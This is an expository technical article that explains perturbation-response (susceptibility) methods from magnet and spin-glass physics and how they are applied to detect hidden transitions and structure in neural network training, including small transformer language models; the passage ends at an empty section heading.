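# Perturbation-response methods for detecting hidden structure in neural network training

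## Phase transitions, order parameters and responses

Perturbation-response methods disturb a system slightly and measure what changes in order to learn how the system is organised. They come from physics, where a researcher might put a material in a weak magnetic field and infer its internal arrangement from the response. Since 2025 several groups have used the same approach on artificial neural networks. The disturbance may be a small change in the training data or in the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs). The aim is to find internal structure, or abrupt reorganisations during training, that the usual summary measures do not show. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of internal structure from condensed matter physics, in which structure is whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses to outside disturbances.

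Most of the vocabulary comes from the physics of magnets.

### A magnet in a weak field

A piece of iron contains many atomic magnetic moments, which physicists call spins. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way, but heat disrupts this alignment. At high temperature the spins point in all directions and their sum, the net magnetisation, is zero. Below a critical temperature, about 1,043 kelvin for iron, more spins point one way than any other, even without an external magnetic field. The disordered and aligned arrangements are two phases of the same material, and the change between them is a phase transition.

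Magnetisation is the order parameter of this transition, a quantity chosen because it distinguishes the two phases. It is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies to bring about the transition. As iron cools through its critical temperature, the magnetisation grows continuously from zero, so physicists call the transition continuous. Boiling is a first-order transition because the density of water changes discontinuously.

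Now apply a weak field of strength H. In thermal equilibrium the probability of an arrangement σ, with energy E(σ) and magnetisation M(σ), is

p(σ) ∝ exp[−β(E(σ) − H·M(σ))],

where β is the inverse of the temperature in suitable units. The field lowers the energy of arrangements that point along it, so they become slightly more probable and the average magnetisation ⟨M⟩ shifts. The susceptibility is the rate of that shift at zero field:

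χ = ∂⟨M⟩/∂H at H = 0.

When the field is weak enough, doubling it doubles the change in magnetisation, which physicists call the regime of linear response. The susceptibility is positive when the material's magnetisation reinforces the field, as in a paramagnet, and negative when it opposes the field, as in a diamagnet.

Well above the critical temperature, the susceptibility of a magnet follows the Curie–Weiss law, which Vincent (2022), in *Spin glass experiments*, writes as M/H ∝ C/(T − θ). The constant C depends on the size of the individual moments, and θ on the strength of their interactions. By this formula, the same weak field magnetises a sample a hundred times as strongly at one degree above θ as at a hundred degrees above it. Very close to the transition the power law changes, but the susceptibility still grows without limit. It grows because spins become correlated over longer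 distances, so a field that tips one spin also tips many around it. Far below the critical temperature most spins are already aligned, so a weak field has little effect. The susceptibility therefore peaks at the transition, and an experimenter cooling iron can see it rise before any spontaneous magnetisation appears. Researchers who study neural networks hope for a similar signal.

### Finite systems and smooth crossovers

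An infinite susceptibility requires an infinite system. In a magnet with a finite number of spins, each pointing up or down, ⟨M⟩ is a ratio of two finite sums of exponentials. Both sums vary smoothly with temperature and field, and the denominator is never zero, so no average can jump or become infinite. A real piece of iron has so many spins that this smoothing of the transition is too small to detect. In a simulation of a few hundred spins, it is easy to see because the susceptibility has a peak of finite height and noticeable width.

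A rounded peak alone does not establish a phase transition, because a system can also pass from one regime to another without one, which physicists call a smooth crossover. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, describe a crossover as a feature that stays rounded and finite however large the system becomes. Distinguishing the two requires measurements at several system sizes. At a true continuous transition, the peak grows taller and narrower as the system grows, whereas at a crossover its height levels off. Bi and colleagues point out that a steep curve from training runs at a single size is not enough for a testable claim of a phase transition.

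Neural networks are finite, and it is not obvious what "size" should mean for them. It could mean the number of weights, the number of layers or the extent of the task, and tests of scaling with size may give different results depending on the choice.

### Spin glasses and the meaning of "hidden"

A spin glass is a magnetic material in which the interactions between spins have random signs. Physicists first studied spin glasses in metals such as gold or silver containing a few per cent of iron or manganese atoms. The distance between two of these iron or manganese atoms determines whether their spins have lower energy when parallel or when opposed. If spin A should be parallel to B, and B to C, but A opposed to C, no arrangement satisfies all three constraints. Such conflicts are called frustration, and Vincent notes that they produce a huge number of different arrangements with similar energies.

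Below a characteristic glass temperature the spins freeze. Each keeps a preferred direction, but the directions form a random pattern and cancel in the sum, so the net magnetisation in zero field is zero above the glass temperature and zero below it. Judged by the order parameter of an ordinary magnet, nothing has happened. Edwards and Anderson proposed a different one in 1975. In its usual form, one takes the thermal average of each spin, squares it, and then averages over the sample:

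q = (1/N) Σ ⟨Sᵢ⟩².

Squaring removes the signs, so spins frozen in opposite directions no longer cancel. Each spin fluctuates around zero above the glass temperature, so q is zero there and becomes positive below it.

The linear susceptibility of a spin glass stays finite at the transition but has a cusp, or sharp corner, there. In iron, the linear susceptibility diverges because the correlations between distant spins all have the same sign and add up. In a spin glass, positive and negative correlations cancel in the sum, as *Non-linear susceptibility in glassy systems* explains. In the simplest theory, for spins with values +1 and −1, this leaves only each spin's own response, which gives χ = (1 − q)/T within one frozen state. On cooling, χ rises as 1/T until q starts to grow and offsets the increase in 1/T. *Mean field theory of spin glasses* (2010) derives the resulting cusp for continuous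 transitions of this kind.

A stronger signal appears only beyond linear response. Vincent expands the susceptibility in powers of the field,

χ = χ₀ − a₃H² + a₅H⁴ − …,

where χ₀ is the linear part. The coefficients a₃ and a₅ diverge at the glass temperature, because they depend on squared correlations, in which the signs again drop out. Measuring them is laborious. It takes many readings at different fields and temperatures close to the transition, followed by careful extrapolation to zero field. In the example Vincent reproduces, silver with 0.5 per cent manganese and a glass temperature of 2.70 kelvin, the non-linear part of the susceptibility depends ever more steeply on the field as the sample cools towards that temperature.

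Some transitions are harder to detect than those marked by a cusp. *Mean field theory of spin glasses* also treats models in which the frozen states appear discontinuously. At the temperature where they appear, the ordinary linear susceptibility varies smoothly, with no corner, while the susceptibility of a single frozen state jumps. Whether a susceptibility measurement detects the transition can therefore depend on which susceptibility it uses.

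A transition is hidden only relative to a chosen measure. When a spin glass freezes, its net magnetisation shows no sign of the transition, its linear susceptibility has a modest cusp, and its non-linear susceptibility diverges. Anyone who reports a hidden transition in a neural network therefore needs to name both the measure that fails to show it and the measure that does.

### Terms from machine learning

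Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how poorly the network's outputs fit the examples. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The training loss is this average over the examples used for training, while a validation or test loss is the average over examples held back from training. Because each loss averages many predictions, improvements on some can cancel deterioration on others.

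A checkpoint is the saved state of a network at one moment of training. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the data. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also let each seed determine which examples went into the training set, so differences between their runs reflect both the choice of examples and the effects of initialisation and optimisation. Bi and colleagues used the same data split for all seeds under a given condition, so differences between those runs reflect only the initial weights and the course of optimisation.

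Most language models in this field are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes a transformer as a stack of layers that read from and write to a shared set of numbers at each position in the text. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much each earlier token should count and copies forward a mixture of their information in those proportions. The other parts of a standard layer transform the information at each position separately. Baker and colleagues used a small transformer with about three million weights. Its two layers contain only attention heads, eight in each.

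Attention heads can learn induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Prior Art" and later "Prior" again, a network capable of induction raises the probability of "Art". To separate induction from knowledge of common phrases, Baker and colleagues count a repetition as an induction pattern only if the second token follows the first at most five per cent of the time in general. The mechanism needs two heads. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before, and a head in a later layer uses that record to find which token followed the current one last time.

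Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has memorised its training data. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Chen and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs for training. In such experiments, accuracy on the training pairs soon reaches its ceiling, while accuracy on the other pairs (test accuracy) stays poor and then rises within a short stretch of training. In their thirty runs, test accuracy reached 99 per cent between epochs 170 and 182 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Training accuracy does not show this change because it is already at its ceiling, but the change is not hidden from anyone who can measure test accuracy.

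In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to produce Shakespearean text one character at a time, and tracked the length, correctness and variety of the words it generated. These measures changed together early in training, but the training and validation losses showed no corresponding feature. The study covers one small model and one body of text, so it is too narrow to distinguish a transition from a crossover. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, writing about sudden new abilities in large models, also showed that a score that counts only complete successes can rise steeply while the underlying skill improves gradually. Hong and Hong answer that several of their measures are continuous. The objection still applies to their count of correct words, because one wrong letter makes a word incorrect,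 and steady improvement in single letters could therefore produce a rapid increase in correct words.

### Four quantities that share a name

Papers on neural networks use "susceptibility" or "sensitivity" for at least four different things, and a large value of one implies nothing about the others.

*Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) studies how signals travel through untrained networks with random weights. Each layer multiplies a small change in a signal's overall strength by a factor called the parallel susceptibility, and the squared distance between two nearby inputs by a factor called the perpendicular susceptibility. A factor of 1.1 per layer compounds to almost 7 after twenty layers, and a factor of 0.9 shrinks to about an eighth, so a deep network passes signals on faithfully only if both susceptibilities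 are close to 1.

Lesser and Chowdhury control this behaviour by varying the fraction of neurons that apply a function called Swish, under which signals grow, instead of Tanh, under which they fade. Their theory predicts that the two effects balance at a fraction of 32/35, or about 0.91, for very weak inputs. In simulations with stronger inputs, they found the balance near 0.83. Depth corresponds to system size here, and the change is gradual in shallow networks and sharper in deeper ones, as expected for a rounded transition. They also trained networks on images and got the best results at an intermediate fraction. However, those networks had only two hidden layers, and by the paper's reasoning shallow networks depend little on the exact fraction, so this is weak evidence that the transition plays a role in learning. Susceptibility in this sense describes how an untrained network responds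 to a changed input. It carries no information about structure that a network has learned, and it is not used below.

To test how sensitive training is to a disturbance, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, copy a checkpoint, change one copy by a tiny amount, continue training both on identical data, and measure how far the two runs move apart. After 200 steps from one checkpoint of a language model with 77 million weights, the two copies' steps differed by 96 per cent of their own size; from a later checkpoint, they differed by 4 per cent. The separation hardly depended on whether the initial change to the weights was one part in a million or one in ten thousand. The response was therefore far from linear by then, since a hundredfold larger disturbance would have a hundredfold larger effect in a linear regime. A large separation shows that training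 amplifies small differences from that point onwards, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the network is also reorganising itself there.

Other researchers train many networks from different seeds and call the variance of some measure between the runs a susceptibility. The justification comes from physics, where the response of a system in equilibrium to a weak field is proportional to the size of its spontaneous fluctuations, so physicists can measure either one. Chen and colleagues use the variance of the summed squared weights over thirty runs. Bi and colleagues use the variance of a measure of how strongly the network's internal activity concentrates in a few directions, over fifty runs per condition. Chen and colleagues state that their runs are not an equilibrium ensemble, and Bi and colleagues state that their quantity is not a literal thermodynamic response. "Variance between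 runs" is a safer name for this quantity, because it can peak even when no single network is unusually responsive. If all runs go through the same change at slightly different moments, the variance between them peaks midway through the change.

The closest counterpart to the magnet is the susceptibility that Baker and colleagues define. They start from one trained checkpoint, with weights w₀, and construct a probability distribution over the weights w around it, the local posterior:

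p(w) ∝ exp[−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²].

Here L is the loss, n a number of examples, β again an inverse temperature, and γ sets how strongly the distribution penalises distance from the checkpoint. Low loss corresponds to low energy in the magnet. The magnetic field corresponds to a change in the data, which replaces a small fraction h of the usual text with text of another kind, such as computer code. The magnetisation corresponds to an observable, meaning any number computed from the weights. The observable used here is the increase in loss when only the weights of one component, such as a single attention head, move away from the checkpoint. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of this observable changes with h, at h = 0, divided by nβ. Below, "susceptibility" has this meaning unless stated otherwise.

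The local posterior has the same mathematical form as the magnet's equilibrium distribution, so the link between response and fluctuation holds exactly for it, whereas for a collection of training runs the link is only an analogy. However, the researcher constructs this distribution around a finished checkpoint without retraining the network, so it remains an empirical question whether a network trained on the altered data would change as the susceptibility predicts.

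## How a response is calculated, and which transitions it can show

Calculating a susceptibility directly would require sampling weights once for the original data and again for each alteration. By an identity from statistical physics, the response equals a covariance under the original data, so only the first set of samples is needed.

### From a derivative to a covariance

Let q be the original data distribution, L(w) the average loss on data from q of a network with weights w, and π(w) a prior, meaning a fixed weighting of the possible weight settings. The posterior is

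p(w) ∝ exp[−nβL(w)] π(w).

Let q′ be a second distribution, such as computer code, on which the average loss is L′(w). Replacing a fraction h of the data gives the mixture

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′.

Because the loss is an average over the data, the loss on the mixture is L_h = (1 − h)L + hL′. It changes with h at the constant rate ΔL = L′ − L.

The average of an observable φ under the altered posterior is a ratio of two integrals:

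⟨φ⟩_h = N(h)/Z(h), where

N(h) = ∫ φ(w) exp[−nβL_h(w)] π(w) dw and Z(h) = ∫ exp[−nβL_h(w)] π(w) dw.

Only the exponential depends on h, and differentiating it produces a factor of −nβΔL(w). At h = 0 this gives N′/Z = −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ and Z′/Z = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩. The quotient rule then gives

d⟨φ⟩/dh = N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z) = −nβ[⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩].

The square bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, so dividing by nβ leaves

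χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0 = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

This is the fluctuation-response identity. The minus sign appears because the mixture makes weights more probable if they do relatively well on the new data (low ΔL). The average of φ therefore rises when φ tends to be large where ΔL is low. Baker and colleagues prove the identity in this form. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer on the theory, note that Bayesian statisticians had found the same result when studying how sensitive a posterior is to individual observations. The proof involves no approximation and does not require a well-trained network, but it does require weights distributed according to the exponential formula above.

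A single set of samples covers every possible alteration of the data. Write ℓ_z(w) for the loss on one example z, which for a language model is one token in its context. The response to giving that example slightly more weight is

χ_z = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L),

and the susceptibility to any distribution q′ is the average of χ_z over examples drawn from q′. Over the original data the χ_z average to zero, so positive responses to some examples always come with negative responses to others.

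The size of a response depends on the scale of h, which is arbitrary. Replacing a tenth of ordinary web text with computer code is a larger disturbance than replacing it with slightly different web text, even though h is 0.1 in both cases. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into differences in response size between kinds of data.

Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet to show that covariances can reveal structure. They arranged spins in a 20-by-20 grid and removed a column to form a wall between the left and right halves, with a gap one spin wide. They then measured how a single spin in the left half covaried with the total magnetisation of each half. Somewhat above the critical temperature, its covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half, so the wall could be detected without inspecting the grid. Close to the critical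 temperature, the ratio fell towards one because correlations had become long enough to pass through the gap. This is a drawback when looking for transitions, because responses are largest near the critical temperature, where it is hardest to tell from them which part of the system is involved.

### The local posterior

The full posterior covers every weight setting that fits the data, including networks that work differently from the one under study. Sampling it is infeasible for any sizeable network, and Baker and colleagues wanted to describe a particular checkpoint. They therefore used a bell curve centred on the checkpoint's weights w₀ as the prior, which gives the local posterior introduced earlier. Researchers draw approximate samples from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent with added noise.

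The constant γ in the prior's formula acts like the stiffness of a spring. If the loss were completely flat, each weight would fluctuate with variance 1/γ. Because the prior does not depend on h, the derivation is unchanged and the identity remains exact. The resulting number, however, depends on γ as well as on the checkpoint and the data. If the spring is very stiff, the samples mainly reflect the spring, and if it is very weak, they can drift to a different solution. Baker and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30. The loss contributes nβ times its curvature to the total restoring force, so with these values the spring outweighs the loss in every direction where the loss has a curvature below 10.

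### What the choice of observable measures

If φ is the loss on a test example and the perturbation gives more weight to one training example, the susceptibility is −Cov(ℓ_test, ℓ_train), apart from a centring term. This is the Bayesian influence function. The classical influence function similarly measures how much a fitted model's loss on a test example would change if one training example were given more weight. Its formula is −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ΔL, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the minimum.

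Elliott and Murfet show how the two are related when the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. For large nβ the susceptibility is then the classical influence function divided by nβ, plus smaller corrections. In coordinates uᵢ along which the Hessian is diagonal, with curvatures kᵢ,

Cov(φ, ΔL) ≈ (1/nβ) Σᵢ (1/kᵢ)(∂φ/∂uᵢ)(∂ΔL/∂uᵢ).

Dividing by kᵢ makes the flattest directions contribute most, provided φ and ΔL vary along them. Large neural networks usually have many directions with no curvature, and then H has no inverse and the classical formula fails. The covariance still exists, which is the main technical argument for using it.

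For the susceptibility of a component, where the observable is the excess loss K = L − L(w₀), the calculation takes two sets of samples, one in which only the component's weights move and one in which all weights move. Up to a constant factor for each component,

χ_C = −[⟨KΔL⟩_C − ⟨K⟩_C⟨ΔL⟩_all],

where the subscripts show which weights vary. The two averages of ΔL come from different distributions, so χ_C is not a pure covariance. Rearranging gives

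χ_C = −Cov_C(K, ΔL) − ⟨K⟩_C(⟨ΔL⟩_C − ⟨ΔL⟩_all).

The second term can be non-zero even if K and ΔL do not covary within the component. It compares the effect on ΔL of moving one attention head with the effect of moving the whole network.

The constant factor differs between components, and nobody estimates it. As Elliott and Murfet explain, researchers cancel it by rescaling each component's responses to have mean zero and standard deviation one across the examples. This also removes information about overall size. If every response of a head doubled between two checkpoints, the rescaled numbers would stay the same. Comparisons through training therefore require the unscaled values or a separate record of the scale.

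The results form a response matrix, with a row for each data perturbation and a column for each component. In a second simulation, Elliott and Murfet built such a matrix for a magnet with six probe spins and three regions, two of which were separated by a wall. Each probe covaried most strongly with its own region, and probes beside the wall hardly covaried with the region on the other side, so the matrix was enough to recover the layout.

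The excess loss also connects susceptibilities to the local learning coefficient, written λ, a measure of how degenerate the loss is around a checkpoint. Consider the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within a small amount ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a smaller λ means that more weight settings do almost equally well. For one weight with loss w² the interval has width proportional to ε^(1/2), which gives λ = 1/2. For loss w⁴ the bottom is flatter and λ = 1/4. A loss that curves upwards in all d directions has λ = d/2. Sumio Watanabe, who developed the underlying theory, proved that for large nβ

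nβ⟨L − L(w₀)⟩ ≈ λ,

and researchers estimate the coefficient from this average. Baker and colleagues accordingly describe the susceptibility of the excess loss as a kind of rate of change of the learning coefficient. The qualification is necessary because the observable still uses the loss on the original data, whereas the coefficient for the altered data would use the altered loss.

At a minimum the excess loss has no slope, so the leading term of its covariance with ΔL vanishes and the response is of order 1/(nβ)². For a loss with positive curvature in all directions, Elliott and Murfet find two contributions at this order. One depends on how sharply the loss on the chosen example curves compared with the average loss, and the other on the cubic terms of the average loss, which describe how its curvature changes as the weights change. They regard the patterns that Baker and colleagues measured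 as direct evidence of cubic terms. This seems too strong, because the first contribution also varies from example to example and cancels only in the average over all the data. In a purely quadratic landscape with one weight, for example, an example whose loss curves twice as sharply as the average has a covariance of 1/(2(nβ)²) with the excess loss.

### What the theorems guarantee

In practice the true data distribution is unknown, so researchers replace L with the average loss over n examples. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) study this substitution for singular models, in which whole families of weight settings can produce the same predictions. They prove that the difference between the estimated and true susceptibilities tends to zero in probability as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero. Under a stronger condition on the size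 of the losses, the average error also tends to zero. Both limits hold when β = 1/ln n, a choice familiar from Watanabe's work. A million examples then give nβ of about 72,000. For components, the theorem covers the version without the unestimated constant factor.

The proof assumes independent examples, a bounded set of possible weights and a loss that is analytic in the weights, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. The loss and the perturbation must have finite fourth moments, which excludes data where extreme values are too common. The proof also requires relatively finite variance, which for the component observable means roughly that the mean squared change in an example's loss is at most a fixed multiple of the mean change. Some of these assumptions are doubtful for language models. Tokens from the same document are not independent, although one can treat whole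 passages as the examples. Networks that use the common ReLU activation function are not analytic, because the function has a corner at zero.

More seriously, the theorem concerns the difference between two quantities and does not bound the relative error. With a single minimum, the true susceptibility shrinks to zero as nβ grows, so an estimator that always returned zero would also satisfy the theorem. A guarantee about patterns in the response matrix would need errors that shrink faster than the responses. The theorem also assumes exact samples from the posterior, and Elliott and Murfet do not address the bias of SGLD. The nβ = 30 that Baker and colleagues used for three million weights is also not obviously close to the limit.

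### A transition that the mean does not show

A model with a single weight is enough to show how a response can reveal a transition that an average conceals. The model is an illustration constructed for this purpose, and the numbers come from direct calculation. Take the loss

L(w) = aw²/2 + w⁴/4,

with nβ = 100 and no spring. When a is positive, the loss has one minimum at w = 0. When a is negative, zero becomes a local maximum and there are two minima, at w = √−a and w = −√−a. The control parameter is a, which might stand for some feature of the data that changes gradually. Let the observable be φ = w and let the perturbation tilt the loss in favour of positive weights, so that ΔL = −w. The identity then gives χ = −Cov(w, −w), which is the variance of w.

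The loss is the same for w and −w, so the mean of w is zero for every value of a. The transition at a = 0 therefore doesn't show up in the mean, but it does show up in the variance.

| a | Variance of w, full distribution | Variance of w, samples confined to one well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0097 | only one well |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | only one well |
| 0 | 0.068 | only one well |
| −0.5 | 0.48 | 0.013 |
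| −1 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

At a = 1 the weight fluctuates slightly around zero. At a = 0 the quadratic term vanishes, leaving only the weaker quartic term to restrain the weight, so the variance is seven times as large as at a = 1. At a = −1 the weight is near +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the variance is almost one. The change is gradual rather than abrupt because nβ is finite. In this model nβ plays the role of system size. The response before division by nβ is nβ times the variance, and at a = 0 it grows without limit as nβ increases.

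The response at a = −1 is also linear only for extremely small perturbations. A tilt of strength h makes one well more probable than the other, and the mean of w becomes approximately tanh(100h). Extrapolating linearly from the susceptibility gives a mean of 0.99 at h = 0.01, but the actual mean is about 0.76, and a larger tilt can hardly move it above 1.

A real measurement would probably not reproduce the middle column of the table. At a = −1, the barrier between the wells makes the midpoint e²⁵ times less probable than the bottom of either well, so a sampler started in one well would stay there for any practical length of time. It would measure a variance of about 0.005, roughly half the value at a = 1. Elliott and Murfet saw the same effect in a simulated magnet. Below the critical temperature, their sampler became trapped among arrangements magnetised in one direction, and the measured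 covariances collapsed even though the true equilibrium covariances were large. They compare this with the local posterior of a neural network, which also covers a single basin.

Local measurements of the variance therefore rise to a peak near a = 0 and then fall. A researcher with checkpoints at all five values of a would see the peak, but one with checkpoints only at a = 1 and a = −1 would measure 0.0097 and 0.005 and have no reason to suspect a transition. Checkpoints have to be closer together than the width of the peak, and that width is not known in advance.

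The average of w² would reveal the transition even from two widely spaced checkpoints, because it rises from 0.0097 to 0.99 and stays high afterward. It equals the variance in the middle column, since the mean of w is zero, and it is the same whether the samples cover one well or both. Squaring removes the sign, as it does in the Edwards–Anderson order parameter for spin glasses. For a single network, the weight itself would also show the transition, since it moves from zero to about +1 or −1. The mean of w fails to show the transition only when it is taken over both wells, for example over many training runs with different seeds, half of which end in each well. The learning coefficient is 1/2 on either side of the transition and drops to 1/4 at a = 0, so detecting the transition from an estimate of it would also require closely spaced checkpoints.

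### A large response without a transition

The variance can also rise when no transition takes place. Consider a single weight with the quadratic loss L(w) = kw²/2, again constructed for illustration and with the same φ and ΔL. The local posterior is a bell curve, and the susceptibility is

χ = Var(w) = 1/(nβk + γ).

For every positive curvature k, the only minimum is at w = 0. With nβ = 100 and no spring, reducing k from 1 to 0.01 raises the susceptibility from 0.01 to 1, a larger increase than at the transition in the previous example. The valley widens but does not split, and no new structure appears.

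With γ = 10, the susceptibility starts at about 0.009 and rises to only about 0.09, a tenfold increase instead of the earlier hundredfold one. With γ = 300 and nβ = 30, the settings of Baker and colleagues, it would rise from 0.00303 to 0.00333, or about 10 per cent. A stiff spring reduces false alarms from flat directions, but it also suppresses real signals. The signal at a = 0 in the double-well example came from the loss of curvature at the minimum, which a spring masks.

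Using the excess loss as the observable helps with one part of the problem. Without a spring, nβ⟨L − L(w₀)⟩ is exactly 1/2 for any k, because the samples spread out just enough to compensate for the gentler slope. Simple flattening then leaves the estimated learning coefficient unchanged. With a spring the estimate becomes

nβ⟨L − L(w₀)⟩ = (1/2) · nβk/(nβk + γ).

For nβ = 100 and γ = 10, the estimated learning coefficient falls from 0.45 at k = 1 to 0.045 at k = 0.01, although the true coefficient is 1/2 throughout. A researcher who did not vary γ could mistake this for a real tenfold drop. Repeating the measurement at several values of γ would reveal the error, since the estimate moves back towards 1/2 as γ decreases.

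### Whether the identity applies to training

Everything so far concerns a distribution that researchers construct around a checkpoint. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples and does not sample from this distribution. Whether the fluctuations in ordinary training obey a similar identity is an older question.

The main difficulty is the noise. In the Langevin dynamics of physics, random kicks are equally strong in all directions and their strength matches a single temperature. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from differences between batches, and its strength varies with the direction and the position of the weights. Han, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Fluctuation-dissipation Type Theorem in Stochastic Linear Learning*, work through the consequences for the simplest network, a single matrix that maps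 inputs linearly to outputs. Once training has settled into steady fluctuations around the minimum, they derive

AΣ + ΣA = 2D.

Here Σ is the covariance of the weights, D measures the strength of the noise, and A is the matrix of average products between input values, which acts as the restoring force.

The relation was tested on three collections of small images, two of handwritten characters and one of photographs. After the weights had converged, averages over tens of thousands of training steps showed closely matching patterns on the two sides of the relation. D was known only up to an overall constant, so the test did not cover the absolute size of the fluctuations.

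Equilibrium is a stricter condition than a steady state because it requires detailed balance, meaning that every change is as frequent as its reverse. In a steady state, the distribution of the weights stays constant, but the weights can still circulate. Han and colleagues measured this circulation using the antisymmetric part of AΣ. Its largest entry was between 4.5 and 12 per cent of the largest entry of D, which they consider probably insignificant.

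Even without circulation, the fluctuations can differ from those of the local posterior. The noise can be strongest in the steepest directions, with D proportional to A, as in linear regression when the errors have constant size. The relation then makes Σ proportional to the identity matrix, so the weights fluctuate equally in all directions. Under the posterior, they fluctuate most in the flattest directions, which dominate the susceptibility. The parts of a network that respond most can therefore differ between the two distributions, even in a linear model that has fully converged.

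Sho Yaida had already derived relations for networks of any design in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (2018). The simplest follows from a single training step, w → w − ηg, where g is the gradient on a random batch and η the learning rate. The step changes ‖w‖² by −2ηw·g + η²‖g‖². In a steady state the average change must be zero, which gives

⟨w·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨‖g‖²⟩.

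Yaida's relation requires no assumption about the shape of the loss or the form of the noise. Han and colleagues object that its connection with the theorem in physics becomes vague, and report that Yaida's formulas do not reproduce their own result when applied to their linear problem. They suspect that several such relations hold at once. Yaida's relation is also limited as a way to detect hidden structure, because both sides of it are averages over undisturbed training. It can test whether training has reached a steady state, but it does not predict how an observable would respond to different data.

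The steady-state assumption is also least plausible during a transition. A relation of this kind can still hold during gradual change if the fluctuating quantities settle much faster than their surroundings change. Kurikawa and Kaneko (2024), in *Fluctuation-learning relationship in neural networks*, study such a case, with model neurons whose activity settles quickly while the connections between them change slowly. They derive a learning speed proportional to the variance of the activity before learning, and in simulations the formula held well beyond the small changes assumed in its derivation. However, the fluctuations in their model are in the neurons' activity, and their learning rules strengthen connections according to local activity. In the networks considered here, the weights themselves fluctuate, and they may not settle before the next stage of learning begins.

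In *Comparing Dynamics: Deep Neural Networks versus Glassy Systems* (2018), Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues studied neural network training with methods that physicists had developed for glasses. A glass ages, meaning its behaviour depends on how long ago it was cooled, and the equilibrium relation between response and fluctuation no longer holds. They measured how far the weights moved between two moments of training. In networks with more weights than they needed, training slowed because the number of flat directions increased, and late in training the weights diffused along the bottom of the landscape. Networks with too few weights showed typical glassy behaviour. Neither kind of network behaved like a system in equilibrium around one minimum, although a local posterior may still describe the surroundings of a checkpoint while the weights drift slowly.

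In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues asked whether transitions in the posterior correspond to transitions in training. Their network compresses several features into two numbers and then reconstructs the features. A Bayesian transition results from competition between regions of weight space. At β = 1, a region with lowest loss L and learning coefficient λ has a total probability roughly proportional to exp(−nL)·n^(−λ), where n is the number of examples. A simple, degenerate region can therefore dominate when n is small, and a more accurate but more complex one takes over as n grows. For instance, if the second region's loss is 0.01 lower and its coefficient is 2 higher, it takes over at about 1,460 examples.

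Chen, Lau and colleagues found that the important solutions arrange the features as regular polygons, and that the same polygons shape both the Bayesian transitions and the course of stochastic gradient descent. In both cases the network moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex solutions with low loss. This is evidence that the posterior contains information about training, at least in a very small model. However, the Bayesian transitions happen as the number of examples increases, rather than over training time. A local posterior would not show a Bayesian transition between distant regions, because the samples stay in the checkpoint's region, whose geometry need not change when another region becomes more probable.

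More recent work on susceptibilities largely avoids the equilibrium assumption. Baker and colleagues use the local posterior to probe a given checkpoint, and don't claim that their trained networks are draws from the global posterior. A separate line of research starts from the distribution of networks that training produces. In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used a framework of this kind to prove a consistency result for attributing a network's behaviour to its training data. Elliott and Murfet cite this result, which is related to theirs.

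## Sampling around trained language models

The fluctuation-response identity lets researchers measure a response by sampling from a checkpoint's local posterior. Baker and colleagues did this for a small language model that George Wang and others had studied with different methods in 2024. They could therefore compare the structure they inferred from the responses with mechanisms already known from other work.

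### From a checkpoint to a response matrix

The model is the two-layer, three-million-weight transformer introduced earlier. Its training text came from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, computer code, scientific papers, patents, court opinions, emails and other writing.

For each head, Baker and colleagues start at the finished checkpoint and let only that head's weights move. One SGLD step changes them by

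Δw = −(ε/2)[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + √ε·η.

Here ε is the step size, L_m is the loss on a small random batch of text, and η is a vector of random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The first term in the brackets pushes the weights towards lower loss and the second pulls them back to the checkpoint, while the noise keeps them moving. If the step is small enough, the weights visited over a long run are approximately a sample from the local posterior. Each run is called a chain. Baker and colleagues used four chains with ε = 0.001.

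At each draw, they record the average loss and the loss on every token in a fixed collection of texts. They estimate the whole-network average in the formula from further chains in which all the network's weights move. They then use the averages and products of these recorded losses to calculate one susceptibility for each pair of head and token.

The results for one layer form a response matrix with eight columns, one per head. Each row is a token in context, with 20,000 tokens taken from each of more than a dozen datasets, most of them sections of the Pile. Baker and colleagues standardise each column before analysing the matrix.

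### Expression and suppression

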